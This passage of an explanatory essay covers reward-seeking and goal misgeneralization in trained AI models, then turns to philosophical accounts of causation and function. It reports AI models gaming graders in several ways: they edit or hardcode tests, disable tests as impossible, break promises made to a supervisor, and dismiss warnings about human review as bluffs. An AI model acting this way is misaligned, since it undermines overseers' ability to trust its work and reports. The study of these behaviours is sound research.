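| Underperforming on purpose in a quiz | 23.5%, 54.5% | 1.7%, 10.8% |

The drop in the log test could mean that the model now behaves well for the intended reasons, or that it has stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. Such reasoning seems to be rare in actual use. They confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of recent internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and in about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

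### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

To learn whether a belief about the grader affects what a model does, an experimenter has to change the belief. The easiest way is to put new information in the prompt. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. In related tests, the checkpoint sometimes followed such a hint despite a warning that people would review its reasoning, dismissing the warning as a bluff.

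Prompts are an unreliable way to find out whether a model acts on beliefs about its grader, because models often suspect they are being tested. One model reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that. Such a model behaves just like one that cares about the user.

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the belief through further training. For each claim they wanted a model to believe, they generated about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and papers, written as if the claim were true. They then fine-tuned the model to predict this text. The documents described what someone preferred but never showed an AI acting on the preference, because the model might then have just imitated that AI.

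They started with harmless questions of programming style, such as whether to build a list with an explicit loop or a compact expression called a list comprehension. In early trials, they taught each model about only one party's preference, and this failed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required list comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and used them. Similarly, a model that learns that the grader likes list comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake.

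The solution was to set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader G prefers a feature f while another party D prefers its opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse. With R for how often the feature appears in a copy's code, the measure is

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

A positive gap means that the grader's preference has more influence than the other party's. A model that gave both parties equal weight would score zero, so a gap of zero doesn't mean that the model ignores the grader.

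To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the gaps always favored the party the model had learned to please. For the grader's version, the gap between grader and users on list comprehensions was 81 percentage points. The method also worked on three other coding tests, except that the users' version leaned slightly toward the grader in all three. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favored the grader and the users' version had learned its role least well. If so, the method still detects changes, because that version had moved toward users compared with the original, but a small gap in the grader's favor is weak evidence about a single model.

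### Promises that depend on the grader

The researchers then applied the method to four o3 checkpoints from before safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each to cover every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The gap in the grader's favor, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to documents in general. The gap in the grader's favor clearly grew on short programming problems, but the results were mixed on two of the other main tests.

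In a further experiment, on honesty, a supervisor made the model promise not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its coding task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
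|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points at the early checkpoint to 78 at the late one. Believing that the grader rewards completion multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. In one example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that its grader would probably run the tests, made the promise and broke it. A second test, which tempts the model to falsify regulatory reports, also showed a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late one.

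The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion changed its behavior little. Its behavior changed a lot when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. This would make sense if the checkpoint already acted as though graders reward completion, as graders in coding tasks usually do.

Models that have learned to cheat provide another test, because they may have learned only a narrow trick. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had used reinforcement learning on coding tasks to produce two models that edit the test files instead of solving the problem. Højmark and colleagues measured how far each model's use of list comprehensions, which are unrelated to editing tests, shifted toward the grader's preference. The average shift was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b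 and 86 in the version that cheats. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, it was 2 points before the training and 15 after. A narrow habit of editing test files can't explain why the models also follow the grader's preference in programming style. Learning to cheat seems to have made them respond more to the grader in general, though much less so in Kimi.

The experiment resembles outcome devaluation, but it changes which action earns the grader's approval, not how much that approval matters to the model. A closer equivalent would convince the model that nobody will grade its answer and test whether it stops following the grader's preferences. The experiment also differs in that fine-tuning changes the weights, so the conclusion that these checkpoints consult a representation of what the grader rewards depends on the documents having changed little besides the beliefs. The tests on models with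 known targets support this, but the researchers didn't broadly check for other changes in behavior.

### How far the result extends

The o3 checkpoints all came from a single run and had not yet received safety training, so the results don't show how strongly the released o3, or any other released model, follows its grader. One of the researchers took the evidence as a whole to mean that safety training reduces or hides the tendency without eliminating it.

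Good behavior learned beforehand may not prevent later training from teaching a model to cheat. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) first trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on a set of principles that included never gaming an evaluation. Further reinforcement learning in coding environments that rewarded cheating still taught it to cheat on similar tasks. However, it continued to cheat less than the original model on plain-text tasks whose prompts described an exploitable grading rule. The experiment shows that the order of training matters, though it did not measure the model's beliefs about a grader.

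Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of setting. A model might think about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation. Most of their tests used short coding tasks, and models didn't always recall the documents in more complicated ones. A small gap in a new setting could therefore mean that the model isn't seeking reward there, or only that it didn't recall the new belief.

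The method also doesn't show why a model seeks reward. A terminal reward-seeker pursues the grader's approval as an end in itself. An instrumental one pursues it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to its weights. Both do what the grader rewards while it is evaluating them, but the second has no reason to continue once the grader can no longer affect what it cares about. One of the researchers who studied o3 thought nobody could tell which kind it was. Nearly any question touching on reward led the model into long reasoning about what the question was testing.

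### Evidence from inside the models

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic built a model to pursue its grader's approval. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. One supposed error was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors, and it began to exploit the other five as well.

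The model also exploited errors that it first read about in a prompt. In one test, the prompt contained several news articles, including one reporting that reward models tend to score answers higher when they contain code blocks. When a user asked about a different article, on solar panels, the model added a needless code block to its answer. The weights stayed fixed and only the text changed, so the test avoids the main weakness of the fine-tuning method. The model chose its answer using information about what its grader rewards. But the researchers had trained it to do this, so the result proves that a language model can have such an objective, not that ordinary training produces one.

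Marks and colleagues then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data discovered the objective, and the fourth, which could only send it questions, did not. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activity into many components, some of which people can interpret. This led the team to the documents about reward models, but a simpler text search could have found them too. So the audit is better evidence that investigators can uncover such an objective than that they can locate it inside the network. By the researchers' definition, a model has an objective if it behaves consistently with that objective in many settings, including new ones, even if the network doesn't represent the objective internally.

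Højmark and colleagues also cite internal evidence that Anthropic found in two of its models, neither of which had been trained for this purpose. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, pushing the activity away from a representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered the reward it earned in training.

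A model may respond when researchers push its activity in some direction even if it doesn't normally rely on that direction, so such results need careful interpretation. In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both whether Qwen3-4B responded to such a push and whether it normally relied on the direction, as it moved through a maze described in text. In each game, an unavoidable wind carried the model to a square worth either 15 points or −15 points. In some games, the model received an announcement three steps earlier of where the wind would take it. The researchers compared the model's activity after good and bad outcomes to find a direction that separated the two.

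Pushing the activity along this direction changed 3.8% of the model's moves, while equally large pushes in other directions changed at most 1%. But the model hardly depended on the direction. When the researchers removed it at three places in the network, the difference between the model's moves after good and bad announcements shrank by only about 2%, too little to distinguish from no effect.

The researchers then trained the model in the maze with reinforcement learning and repeated the tests. Removing the direction now shrank the difference by 19%. The share of variation in the points still to come that the direction explained, beyond what facts such as position and progress explained, rose from 0.03 to 0.38. In this one training run, reinforcement learning made the policy depend more on an internal state related to future reward.

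This is a partial step from a training objective toward a run-time one. Removing the direction left four fifths of the difference, so most of the model's response to the announcements didn't depend on the direction at those places. Li and colleagues also found that the same outcome produced different readings depending on whether an announcement had come first, so the direction doesn't simply measure how good things are. The points were part of the maze, whose rules the prompt explained, so the study doesn't show that the model represented a grader.

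### Why everyday use looks different

MINT Research's *Frontier Model Risks and Assurance* (2026) summarizes a LessWrong essay which argues that models would be hard to work with if they always pursued a grader's approval. A programmer who asked for advice, for example, would get a model that spent its time looking for hidden tests. In evaluations by METR, an organization that tests AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to extract hidden tests, and METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Yet the essay's author used the model almost daily for software work and could not recall seeing it cheat.

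The author explains this by distinguishing reflexes from flexible pursuit. Like the habits of heavily trained rats, a reflex persists regardless of what the model learns about its situation. For example, Claude Fable 5 has verbal mannerisms that persist even after it correctly explains why a particular user dislikes them. A model that flexibly pursued approval would adapt its style to the user or the grader. The author argues that most bad habits people notice in everyday use are reflexes, and that flexible pursuit appears mainly when a task looks like a graded exercise, with a clear goal and a score at the end.

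A researcher behind the o3 studies replied that models cheat fairly often in ordinary programming and that the essay relied too heavily on one person's experience. Nobody had claimed that models cheat all the time. The author accepted that models adapt to what they think a grader wants, so the two disagreed mainly about how often this happens outside tests.

Another reader suggested that the important difference is how long a model works alone. Graded exercises tend to be long and unsupervised, while a programmer working with the model corrects it every few minutes. This reader had left models working for hours on a few hundred tests and found that they had disabled about 15 as impossible and written the expected answers into the code for another 10.

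A third reply was that ordinary helpfulness may be a way of seeking reward. Developers train models on realistic tasks with complicated graders. When a model can't easily guess what such a grader checks, the best way to score well may be to do what the user wants. If so, good behavior in everyday use is not evidence against reward-seeking, since a reward-seeking model would also behave well there.

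The objection succeeds against the claim that models seek reward constantly, but Højmark and colleagues don't make that claim. The essay reports informal observations that Claude models exploited loopholes when given a score to improve, but produced much better work when given the same criteria as a description of what was wanted. The objection suggests a controlled version, in which a model does the same task with and without a score, with the length of the work and the amount of supervision held constant. If the model cheated more with the score, that would support the essay's explanation. If only the length or the supervision made a difference, the second reader would be right. Testing the third reply would require giving released models opposite beliefs about their grader and observing them in ordinary work.

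## Whether training still explains what a frozen network does

In the five-cell corridor, the agent with a table of moves goes left from cell 3 and reaches the food, although nothing in it represents food. The table's entry for cell 3 and the agent's position are enough to produce the move, but most people would explain it by saying that going left earned the most reward in training. The weights and input of any frozen network are likewise enough to produce its output, so the training objective can seem to add nothing to the explanation.

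One version of this worry is easy to answer, because reward remains a cause of what the network does, acting through the weights. Similarly, someone who sees the ninth domino in a row fall can predict the tenth's fall without knowing who pushed the first, but that push is still a cause of the tenth's fall.

A harder objection is that training, though a cause of the network's behavior, may not explain it. *It Is What You Think* quotes an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, in which a brick from Hoboken breaks a window. The brick's weight and speed explain why the window broke, and where it was made is irrelevant. Training might be just as irrelevant to explaining a network's moves.

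Dretske was concerned with people. If brain activity is enough to make an arm move, it is hard to see what a belief or desire adds. Philosophers call this the exclusion problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation*, it extends far beyond minds, because any property that different physical arrangements can produce, including many in biology and geology, may appear to have no effects of its own.

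### Triggering and structuring causes

Dretske argues in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that "why did it do that?" can be two questions. A triggering cause explains why an output occurs now. A structuring cause explains why the system responds to this event with this output and not another. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the difference with a thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause. The thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine because someone wired it that way, and this wiring is the structuring cause.

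*Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) gives another example, in which a friend's garage door opens whenever the day gets warm. A visitor could trace every step from the thermostat's bending metal strip to the garage motor and still wonder why anyone had set it up that way. The friend may have found that opening the door cools the house, or may have done it as a joke.

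Dretske applied the distinction to learned behavior, which he described as the process of an internal state C causing a movement M. Suppose a rat gets food if it presses a lever while a light is on. The light puts the rat into state C, and after training, C leads to a press. The light triggers the press, but the structuring cause is what happened during training, when C accompanied the light and pressing while the light was on brought food. Dretske concluded that C now represents the light and counts as a simple belief. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), he gave the example of a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are its structuring causes.

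When the Kangaroo network punches a monkey, the triggering cause is the last four frames of the game. The structuring causes include the points that punches earned in training. Each reward was also a triggering cause at the time, because it set off a change in the weights. Ludwig similarly observes that whatever caused the thermostat's connection to the heater is a structuring cause only in relation to what the thermostat does later.

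In the two-action policy, two rewarded draws of action A raised its probability from 0.50 to 0.82. If the rule had rewarded only B, the same two draws would have left that probability at 0.50, so the reward accounts for the whole difference. The comparison with the brick fails here because a factory in another town could have made an equally heavy brick, while a different reward would have given the policy different weights.

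Rewards are only one of the structuring causes, along with the starting weights, the network's design and the training examples. Which cause answers a question depends on the alternatives being compared. For example, the Sokoban network's preference for short routes may come partly from its design. An explanation can also cite only the rewards that the network received, not those the reward function would have given in situations that never came up, such as reaching a blue door in Hubinger and colleagues' mazes.

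### Proximate and ultimate causes

Biologists make a similar distinction between proximate and ultimate causes. In 1961 Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had begun to fly south on the night of August 25. For Mayr, the proximate causes were the cold air mass that had passed through that day and the shorter days, which had already made the bird ready to migrate. The ultimate causes were that warblers eat insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter, and that evolution had therefore given them a genetic disposition to leave.

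The cold air explains why the warbler left that night, and the starvation of earlier birds helps explain why cold air in late August leads to flight rather than nest-building. That starvation helps explain the flight even if the warbler is well fed and has no idea that winter is coming. The parallel with Dretske holds in this important respect, because a past reward can help explain a network's move even if nothing in the network represents reward.

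But the two distinctions divide causes differently. Mayr's ultimate causes belong to the history of a species, so biologists usually count what an animal learns in its own lifetime as a proximate cause, whereas Dretske counts the rat's training as a structuring cause. Mayr's proximate causes also include the bird's physiology, which corresponds more to a network's weights than to its input. Dretske's terms suit a trained network better because the training happened to the network itself, not to its ancestors.

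### Explaining the wiring and explaining the act

Many critics complained that Dretske had explained why light leads to pressing in this rat, when they wanted to know why the rat pressed the lever just now. Ludwig argues that when we ask why someone opened a window, we are not asking about that person's learning history. If someone had come into existence five minutes ago, complete with beliefs and desires, we could still explain why they opened the window by citing their wish for fresh air and their belief that opening it would help.

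The reply is that an act can need explaining in more than one way. The light explains why the rat pressed now and not a minute ago. To explain why it responded to the light by pressing and not by grooming itself, we have to refer to its wiring, which came from training. More generally, explaining why a system did A rather than B in a particular situation means identifying whatever made it respond to such situations with A.

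This resembles what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the dual explanandum strategy, in which mental and physical causes explain different properties of the same effect. A standard worry is overdetermination, where an effect has two sufficient causes when one would do. Reward and weights avoid this problem because they are successive steps in one causal chain. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* raises a different objection, that Dretske uses "cause" in two senses, which Dutch separates as *oorzaak* (cause) and *reden* (reason). Whether or not this objection holds for people, it matters less for networks, since a reward changes the weights in the ordinary causal sense.

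Ludwig's example is persuasive because the five-minute-old person has a desire that we can cite. We can likewise explain the Sokoban network's moves by the targets it is building paths toward, without mentioning its training. The table contains nothing comparable, only the entry "left" for cell 3, which barely adds to what we wanted explained. Ludwig was arguing about people's reasons, so applying his argument to networks is a further step. But the argument seems to count much more against Dretske's claim that reasons are structuring causes than against the claim that training explains an amortized policy.

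Ludwig also objects that structuring causes don't get rid of the exclusion problem, because neuroscience can explain without mentioning beliefs how a connection formed, too. The equivalent for a network is a complete record of its weight updates. That record includes the reward, which is one of the numbers in each update, but not what the reward was for, since points awarded by mistake would have produced the same update. So the record supports the claim that reward explains the Kangaroo network's punching, but it doesn't show that the network punches in order to score.

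Another objection is about timing. By Dretske's account, the rat's state C represents the light only once training has given C control over pressing, so representing the light can't explain how C came to cause pressing. The earlier correlation between C and the light explains that. Dretske replied, in comments on a draft of Ludwig's paper, that what C represents still points to the real cause. Ludwig asked why we shouldn't then cite the real cause directly.

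The same question arises for operative goals. Someone who says the table's goal is food may mean only that moves toward food earned reward in training. If so, the goal is a convenient label for the training history and explains nothing that the history doesn't already explain.

Ludwig also doubted that reinforcement could produce an internal state that affects behavior flexibly. Someone who believes that you have insulted them may answer back, hit you or do nothing, depending on what else they believe and want. Reinforcing a link between one state and one movement wouldn't produce that flexibility. Trained networks suggest that reinforcement can do more, at least in simple cases. In the Sokoban network, a high number in a channel for "box right" can lead to different moves depending on the walls and on competing paths. The network learned this from reward alone, because each update adjusts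 the weights that combine internal states as well as those that lead directly to a move.

### Other ways to get the same wiring

Dretske required the wiring to come from learning. Butlin (2022) reports in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that the philosopher Daniel Dennett questioned this in *Ways of Establishing Harmony* (1991), asking why evolution or a designer couldn't set up the same relationship between the environment, the internal state and the behavior. In *The Practical Requirements for Making a Conscious Robot*, Dennett (1994) described a case in which the distinction between learned and built-in wiring hardly matters. Engineers at MIT were building a humanoid robot named Cog that would learn from experience. They could then copy much of what it learned into the next model, Cog-II, which would have it from the start.

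Developers routinely copy a file of trained neural network weights to thousands of computers. None of the copies has ever received a reward, but training still explains what they do because it produced their weights. Suppose a programmer who has never heard of the two-action policy happens to type in the same logits, 0.77 and −0.77. This second policy also picks A 82% of the time, and no test on the two policies could tell them apart, but no reward explains the second policy's behavior.

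Identical systems can have different explanations, so that is not a reason to ignore history. Two neighbors might connect identical thermostats to identical garage doors, one to cool the house and the other as a joke. Dennett's objection shows that learning is not the only possible structuring cause, but learning can still be one when it produced the wiring.

The objection is more serious for Dretske's further claim that only learning turns an internal state into a belief and an output into an action. One defense is that without this learning requirement, a thermostat would count as an agent, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change color at the height of summer. Butlin finds this defense unsatisfying by itself, though he grants Dretske the requirement for the sake of argument.

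### Does selection explain the individual?

Dretske treated evolution differently from learning for a reason he took from the philosopher Elliott Sober. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Sober imagined a classroom that admits only children who read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room reads at that level, but not why any particular child does, which depends on how that child learned to read. Sober thought natural selection works like the admission rule. It explains why a population consists of warblers that fly south, but a particular warbler flies south because of its own genes and development.

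Karen Neander replied, in a 1988 paper and several later ones, that the classroom example leaves out cumulative selection. Suppose a trait needs two mutations, one bird in a thousand carries the first, and the second occurs in one birth in a million. The two will occur together in about one birth in a billion. If selection spreads the first mutation to the whole population, they will occur together in about one birth in a million. Selection therefore helps explain why the complete trait appeared, as well as why it became common.

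Sober answered that this still doesn't explain why a particular bird has the trait, since the bird got its genes from its parents. Some of Sober's defenders add that if selection had gone differently, other birds would have hatched, rather than the same bird with different genes. Neander seems right about how complex traits arise, but Sober's claim about individuals still holds if we accept this view of a bird's identity.

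Gradient training is more like teaching a child to read than admitting only children who already can. The Kangaroo network that punches monkeys is the same network that began with random weights, and the rewards changed it during training. Butlin notes the same general difference, that natural selection acts on populations and learning acts on individual systems. This difference suggests that Sober's doubt has less force for trained networks, but that is an inference Sober and Neander did not draw, since they were writing about organisms.

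In the policy gradient, the reward helps determine how each update changes the network. In evolution, by contrast, mutations arise whether or not they would be useful, and selection acts on them afterward. So even if someone counted the network after each update as a new one, descended from the last, the reward would still help explain why it differed from its predecessor.

Sober's doubt does apply when developers choose among finished networks. Suppose they generate a thousand two-action policies with random logits and keep only those that pick A at least 80% of the time. The filter explains why all the remaining policies favor A, but it didn't cause any of them to favor A. Developers of real models often combine training with this kind of choice, for example by saving many checkpoints and releasing the one that cheats least. Their choice explains why the public gets a model that seldom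 cheats, but they would have to look at how they trained that model to explain why it seldom cheats.

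## Functions that come from training history

If training explains why part of a network does what it does, it may also determine that part's function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function, and philosophers disagree about why. On an etiological account, a thing's function is the past effect that helps explain why it exists or has persisted.

### Effects that explain why a thing is there

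Godfrey-Smith (1993) writes in *Functions* that Larry Wright's 1973 article "decisively re-oriented" the debate about functions. Much of the later work refined Wright's proposal that the function of X is to do Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and the pumping results from having a heart. The noise a heart makes also results from having a heart, but it isn't why animals have hearts.

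In 1976 Christopher Boorse replied with the example of a leaking gas hose. As Butlin recounts it, the leak persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The leak is there because it releases gas, and the escaping gas is a result of the leak. Under Wright's formula, releasing gas is therefore the leak's function, which few people would accept.

Something similar can happen in training. Suppose a network always stands still at the start of a game, so every reward is 0. The baseline is also 0, so every policy-gradient update is 0. The network keeps standing still because doing so prevents it from receiving a reward that would change its behavior. But it would be odd to say that the function of standing still is to prevent that reward.

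Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander dealt with such cases by requiring that a thing with a function have a particular kind of history. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) outlines an account from a 1984 book. Roughly, a thing has the proper function F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F and it exists partly because they did F. A thing can also derive the function F from the device that made it, if that device has the function of bringing about F and normally does so by making things of that kind. The leak meets neither condition, because it is not a copy of earlier leaks and no device made it for a purpose.

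Neander's 1991 version defines a trait's function by what natural selection favored it for. A common objection to such accounts is that William Harvey discovered the function of the heart in the seventeenth century without knowing about natural selection. Neander answered that the account describes what biologists mean by "function" today. Millikan answered that it is a theoretical definition, like the chemist's definition of water as H₂O, and doesn't describe what anyone has in mind. People could recognize water long before they knew its composition.

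Both versions allow for malfunction. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because pumping is what helped earlier hearts get passed on. Both also imply that two identical things can differ in function. Millikan imagines an exact double of a person that forms by accident from scattered molecules. Its heart would pump blood but would have no proper function, since it has no history. Millikan accepts this and compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which looks like gold but isn't.

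### What a part contributes now

In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) rejects the idea that a function explains why something is there. Someone put the pointer on a sundial because they believed its shadow would show the time. But suppose a stone fell onto an old mosaic by chance, and local people have for centuries used its shadow to tell the time. Telling the time may now be the stone's function, but it doesn't explain how the stone got there.

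For Cummins, a part's function is what it contributes to something the whole system can do. On an assembly line, a worker's function is the ability we cite to explain how the line makes its product. A part's function therefore depends on what we are explaining. The heart's function is to pump if we are explaining how the body transports oxygen. Cummins considers such explanations more worthwhile when what the parts do is simpler than what the whole does and different in kind, and when the parts' organization explains much of what the whole can do. It therefore seems pointless to explain the noise of the circulatory system by citing the noise of the heart.

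Taufeeque and colleagues give this type of explanation for how the Sokoban network builds paths. Someone could assign functions to the network's channels and weights in this way without knowing anything about its training.

The network's value output has a function on an etiological account but may have none on Cummins's. Training adjusted this output to estimate future reward, so that is its etiological function. In the frozen network, the estimate doesn't seem to affect the moves. If it doesn't, the value output contributes nothing to the network's ability to solve levels, so it has no function in Cummins's sense relative to that ability.

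Cummins and Millikan also disagree about broken parts. Cummins holds that a part must be capable of performing its function, so if a hardware fault set the "box right" channels to zero, they would no longer have the function of storing moves. Millikan objects that a can opener that can't open cans is still for opening cans. But Millikan accepts Cummins's account as a description of what it is to function *as* something. For example, clouds function as rain producers in the water cycle, although they have no purpose.

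The accounts are compatible because they address different questions. Cummins's account suits an engineer who wants to know how a frozen network works. It doesn't help determine whether past rewards gave the network's dispositions a purpose, which depends on whether training is the kind of history that can do so.

### Is gradient descent the right kind of history?

Some philosophers have extended the etiological account to AI. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) draws on it to explain how the internal states of AI systems could have meaning. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) suggests that the function of a configuration of weights is its role in reducing the loss during training. But the paper considers training crucially different from natural selection, because mutations are random whereas training moves the weights toward lower loss.

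Another difference is that weights don't reproduce. An organism passes on copies of its genes, and some variants leave more copies than others. Ordinary training changes the weights of a single network, and each weight has only one value at a time, so variants don't compete.

Millikan's definition may still apply. Copies of a finished network arguably meet the first condition, since they exist partly because an earlier copy did well in tests. But their functions would then come from the decision to release the model, and the original network would have none. The second condition looks more promising, because people write training programs to produce networks that score well, and a trained network could derive a function from that purpose.

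Justin Garson's generalized account, published in 2017, does not require reproduction. On his account, a thing's function is an activity that helped it to be reproduced or retained when others in the same population were not. One of his main examples is the developing brain, where some connections between neurons survive at the expense of others. Garson still requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of being reproduced or retained. Otherwise, a hard rock that outlasts the softer rocks on a beach would have the function of resisting the waves.

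This requirement fits reinforcement learning better than supervised learning. The two-action policy tries both A and B, they have different results, and A becomes more frequent at B's expense. An image classifier doesn't have to try out labels, because the program already has the right one. Garson was writing about living things, so applying the account to networks is an extrapolation. If the extrapolation holds, a game-playing network's dispositions could have functions even if its individual weights don't.

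Nicholas Shea's 2018 account is more permissive. Butlin reports that Shea lists several processes that can give rise to functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback, instead of looking for one general rule. Both can stabilize a feature because of its effects, and producing those effects is then its function. Shea includes learning because, like selection, it builds complex systems that bring about outcomes reliably. Butlin applies this to neural networks, adding that people designed the learning procedures for a purpose.

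Gradient descent raises a further problem for Shea's account, because each update depends on a forecast. Cummins remarks that a designer puts a part into an artifact because the designer believes it will work, not because it does. A gradient step looks similar, since the program changes a weight because it has calculated that the change should reduce the loss, before the new value has actually done so.

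A network with one weight w and a loss of (w − 3)² shows why this matters less over many steps. If w starts at 0, the gradient is −6, and a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.6. The loss falls from 9 to 5.76, as expected from the gradient. With a step size of 1.2, the weight would jump to 7.2 and the loss would rise to about 17.6, contrary to that expectation. The next update would move the weight back down.

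With the smaller step size, the weight settles near 3. If something moved it to 3.5, the next update would move it to 3.4, and later updates would bring it almost all the way back. Its value now persists because of what it does, since training undoes any change that makes the result worse. This seems to be what Shea means by stabilizing. The forecasts affect how quickly the weight approaches 3, but whether it stays there depends on how the network performs.

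This also gives a way to tell which features have functions. A weight that never affects the output keeps its random starting value throughout training, but training wouldn't correct it if it changed. The network that stands still is similar, because no feedback ever favored standing still over moving.

Random mutation doesn't seem essential either. If useful mutations had been somewhat more common than harmful ones, hearts would still be for pumping. The requirement of copying is harder to dismiss, since Millikan builds it into the definition. But it serves partly to exclude cases like the leaking hose, and requiring corrective feedback excludes them too. Shea's account therefore seems the best fit for trained networks, and on that account gradient descent can confer functions. But the account doesn't determine which functions, because a disposition usually has many effects.

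### The coin at the right-hand end

The best-known example of this difficulty involves CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a single coin at the far right. Only collecting the coin earns a reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network with PPO on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps. The coin was worth 10 points and always lay next to the wall at the right-hand end. The network learned to get there competently. The researchers then put the coin in random places the character could reach. The network still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

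The network often picked up coins anyway, because they lay in its path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their network on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a simple program that only moved right, with random jumps. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to the network's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the network jumped up and down against the right-hand wall forever while the coin lay behind it.

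The coin may still have influenced the network slightly. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often a policy that couldn't see coins would miss them, and their network missed them less often. The two studies used different baselines, so their results can't be compared directly.

An agent that runs to the end may have learned either to move right or to head for the wall. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to find out which.

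| Rule the network might follow | Coin moved | End wall permeable |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Go to the end wall | Passes the coin | Stops at the wall |
| Keep moving right | Passes the coin | Goes through the wall |
| What the network did | Usually passed the coin | Went through all 114 times it reached the wall |

In a test with 950 images, the network's value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the wall was permeable, the estimate peaked just before the character reached it, but the policy kept moving the character right. The policy had come to depend on direction and the value output on the wall, although both had learned from the same rewards in the same training run, so the history of rewards didn't determine what each part of the network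 would respond to.

### Which effect did training select?

In the training levels, a policy that sought the coin would have earned the same reward as one that ran right. This might seem to mean that we can't tell from the training history whether the network's disposition is for getting coins or for reaching the right-hand end.

Sober's *The Nature of Selection* distinguishes selection *of* from selection *for*, using the example of a toy that contains balls of different sizes. Layers of holes let only the smallest balls fall to the bottom, and the smallest balls all happen to be green. Shaking the toy results in selection *of* green balls but selection *for* smallness, because a ball's size determines whether it gets through. A small red ball would also reach the bottom, and a large green one would not.

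In CoinRun, touching the coin triggered the reward, and a character that reached the wall without the coin would have earned nothing. Reaching the wall accompanied the reward but did not cause it. There was therefore selection of policies that reach the wall, but selection for getting the coin. So the training history can distinguish the two goals even though they earned equal rewards.

Unlike arriving at the wall, running right helped cause the reward, by bringing the character to the coin. Running right and getting the coin can both be functions of the network, just as contracting and delivering oxygen can both be functions of a heart, whose contractions move the blood that delivers oxygen. The network is disposed to run right, and training reinforced that disposition because running right led to coins. When the coin is elsewhere, the network still runs right but doesn't get the coin. The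 network is intact, but the conditions under which running right leads to coins are missing, just as a healthy heart can't deliver oxygen in an animal that has lost its blood.

Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments has the same structure. The network collected keys in a maze and used them to open chests, and it was rewarded only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so almost any key was worth collecting. When the researchers tested it with twice as many keys as chests, the network went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory. Training had reinforced key collecting because it led to open chests, but the trained network tended to collect keys whether or not another key would help.

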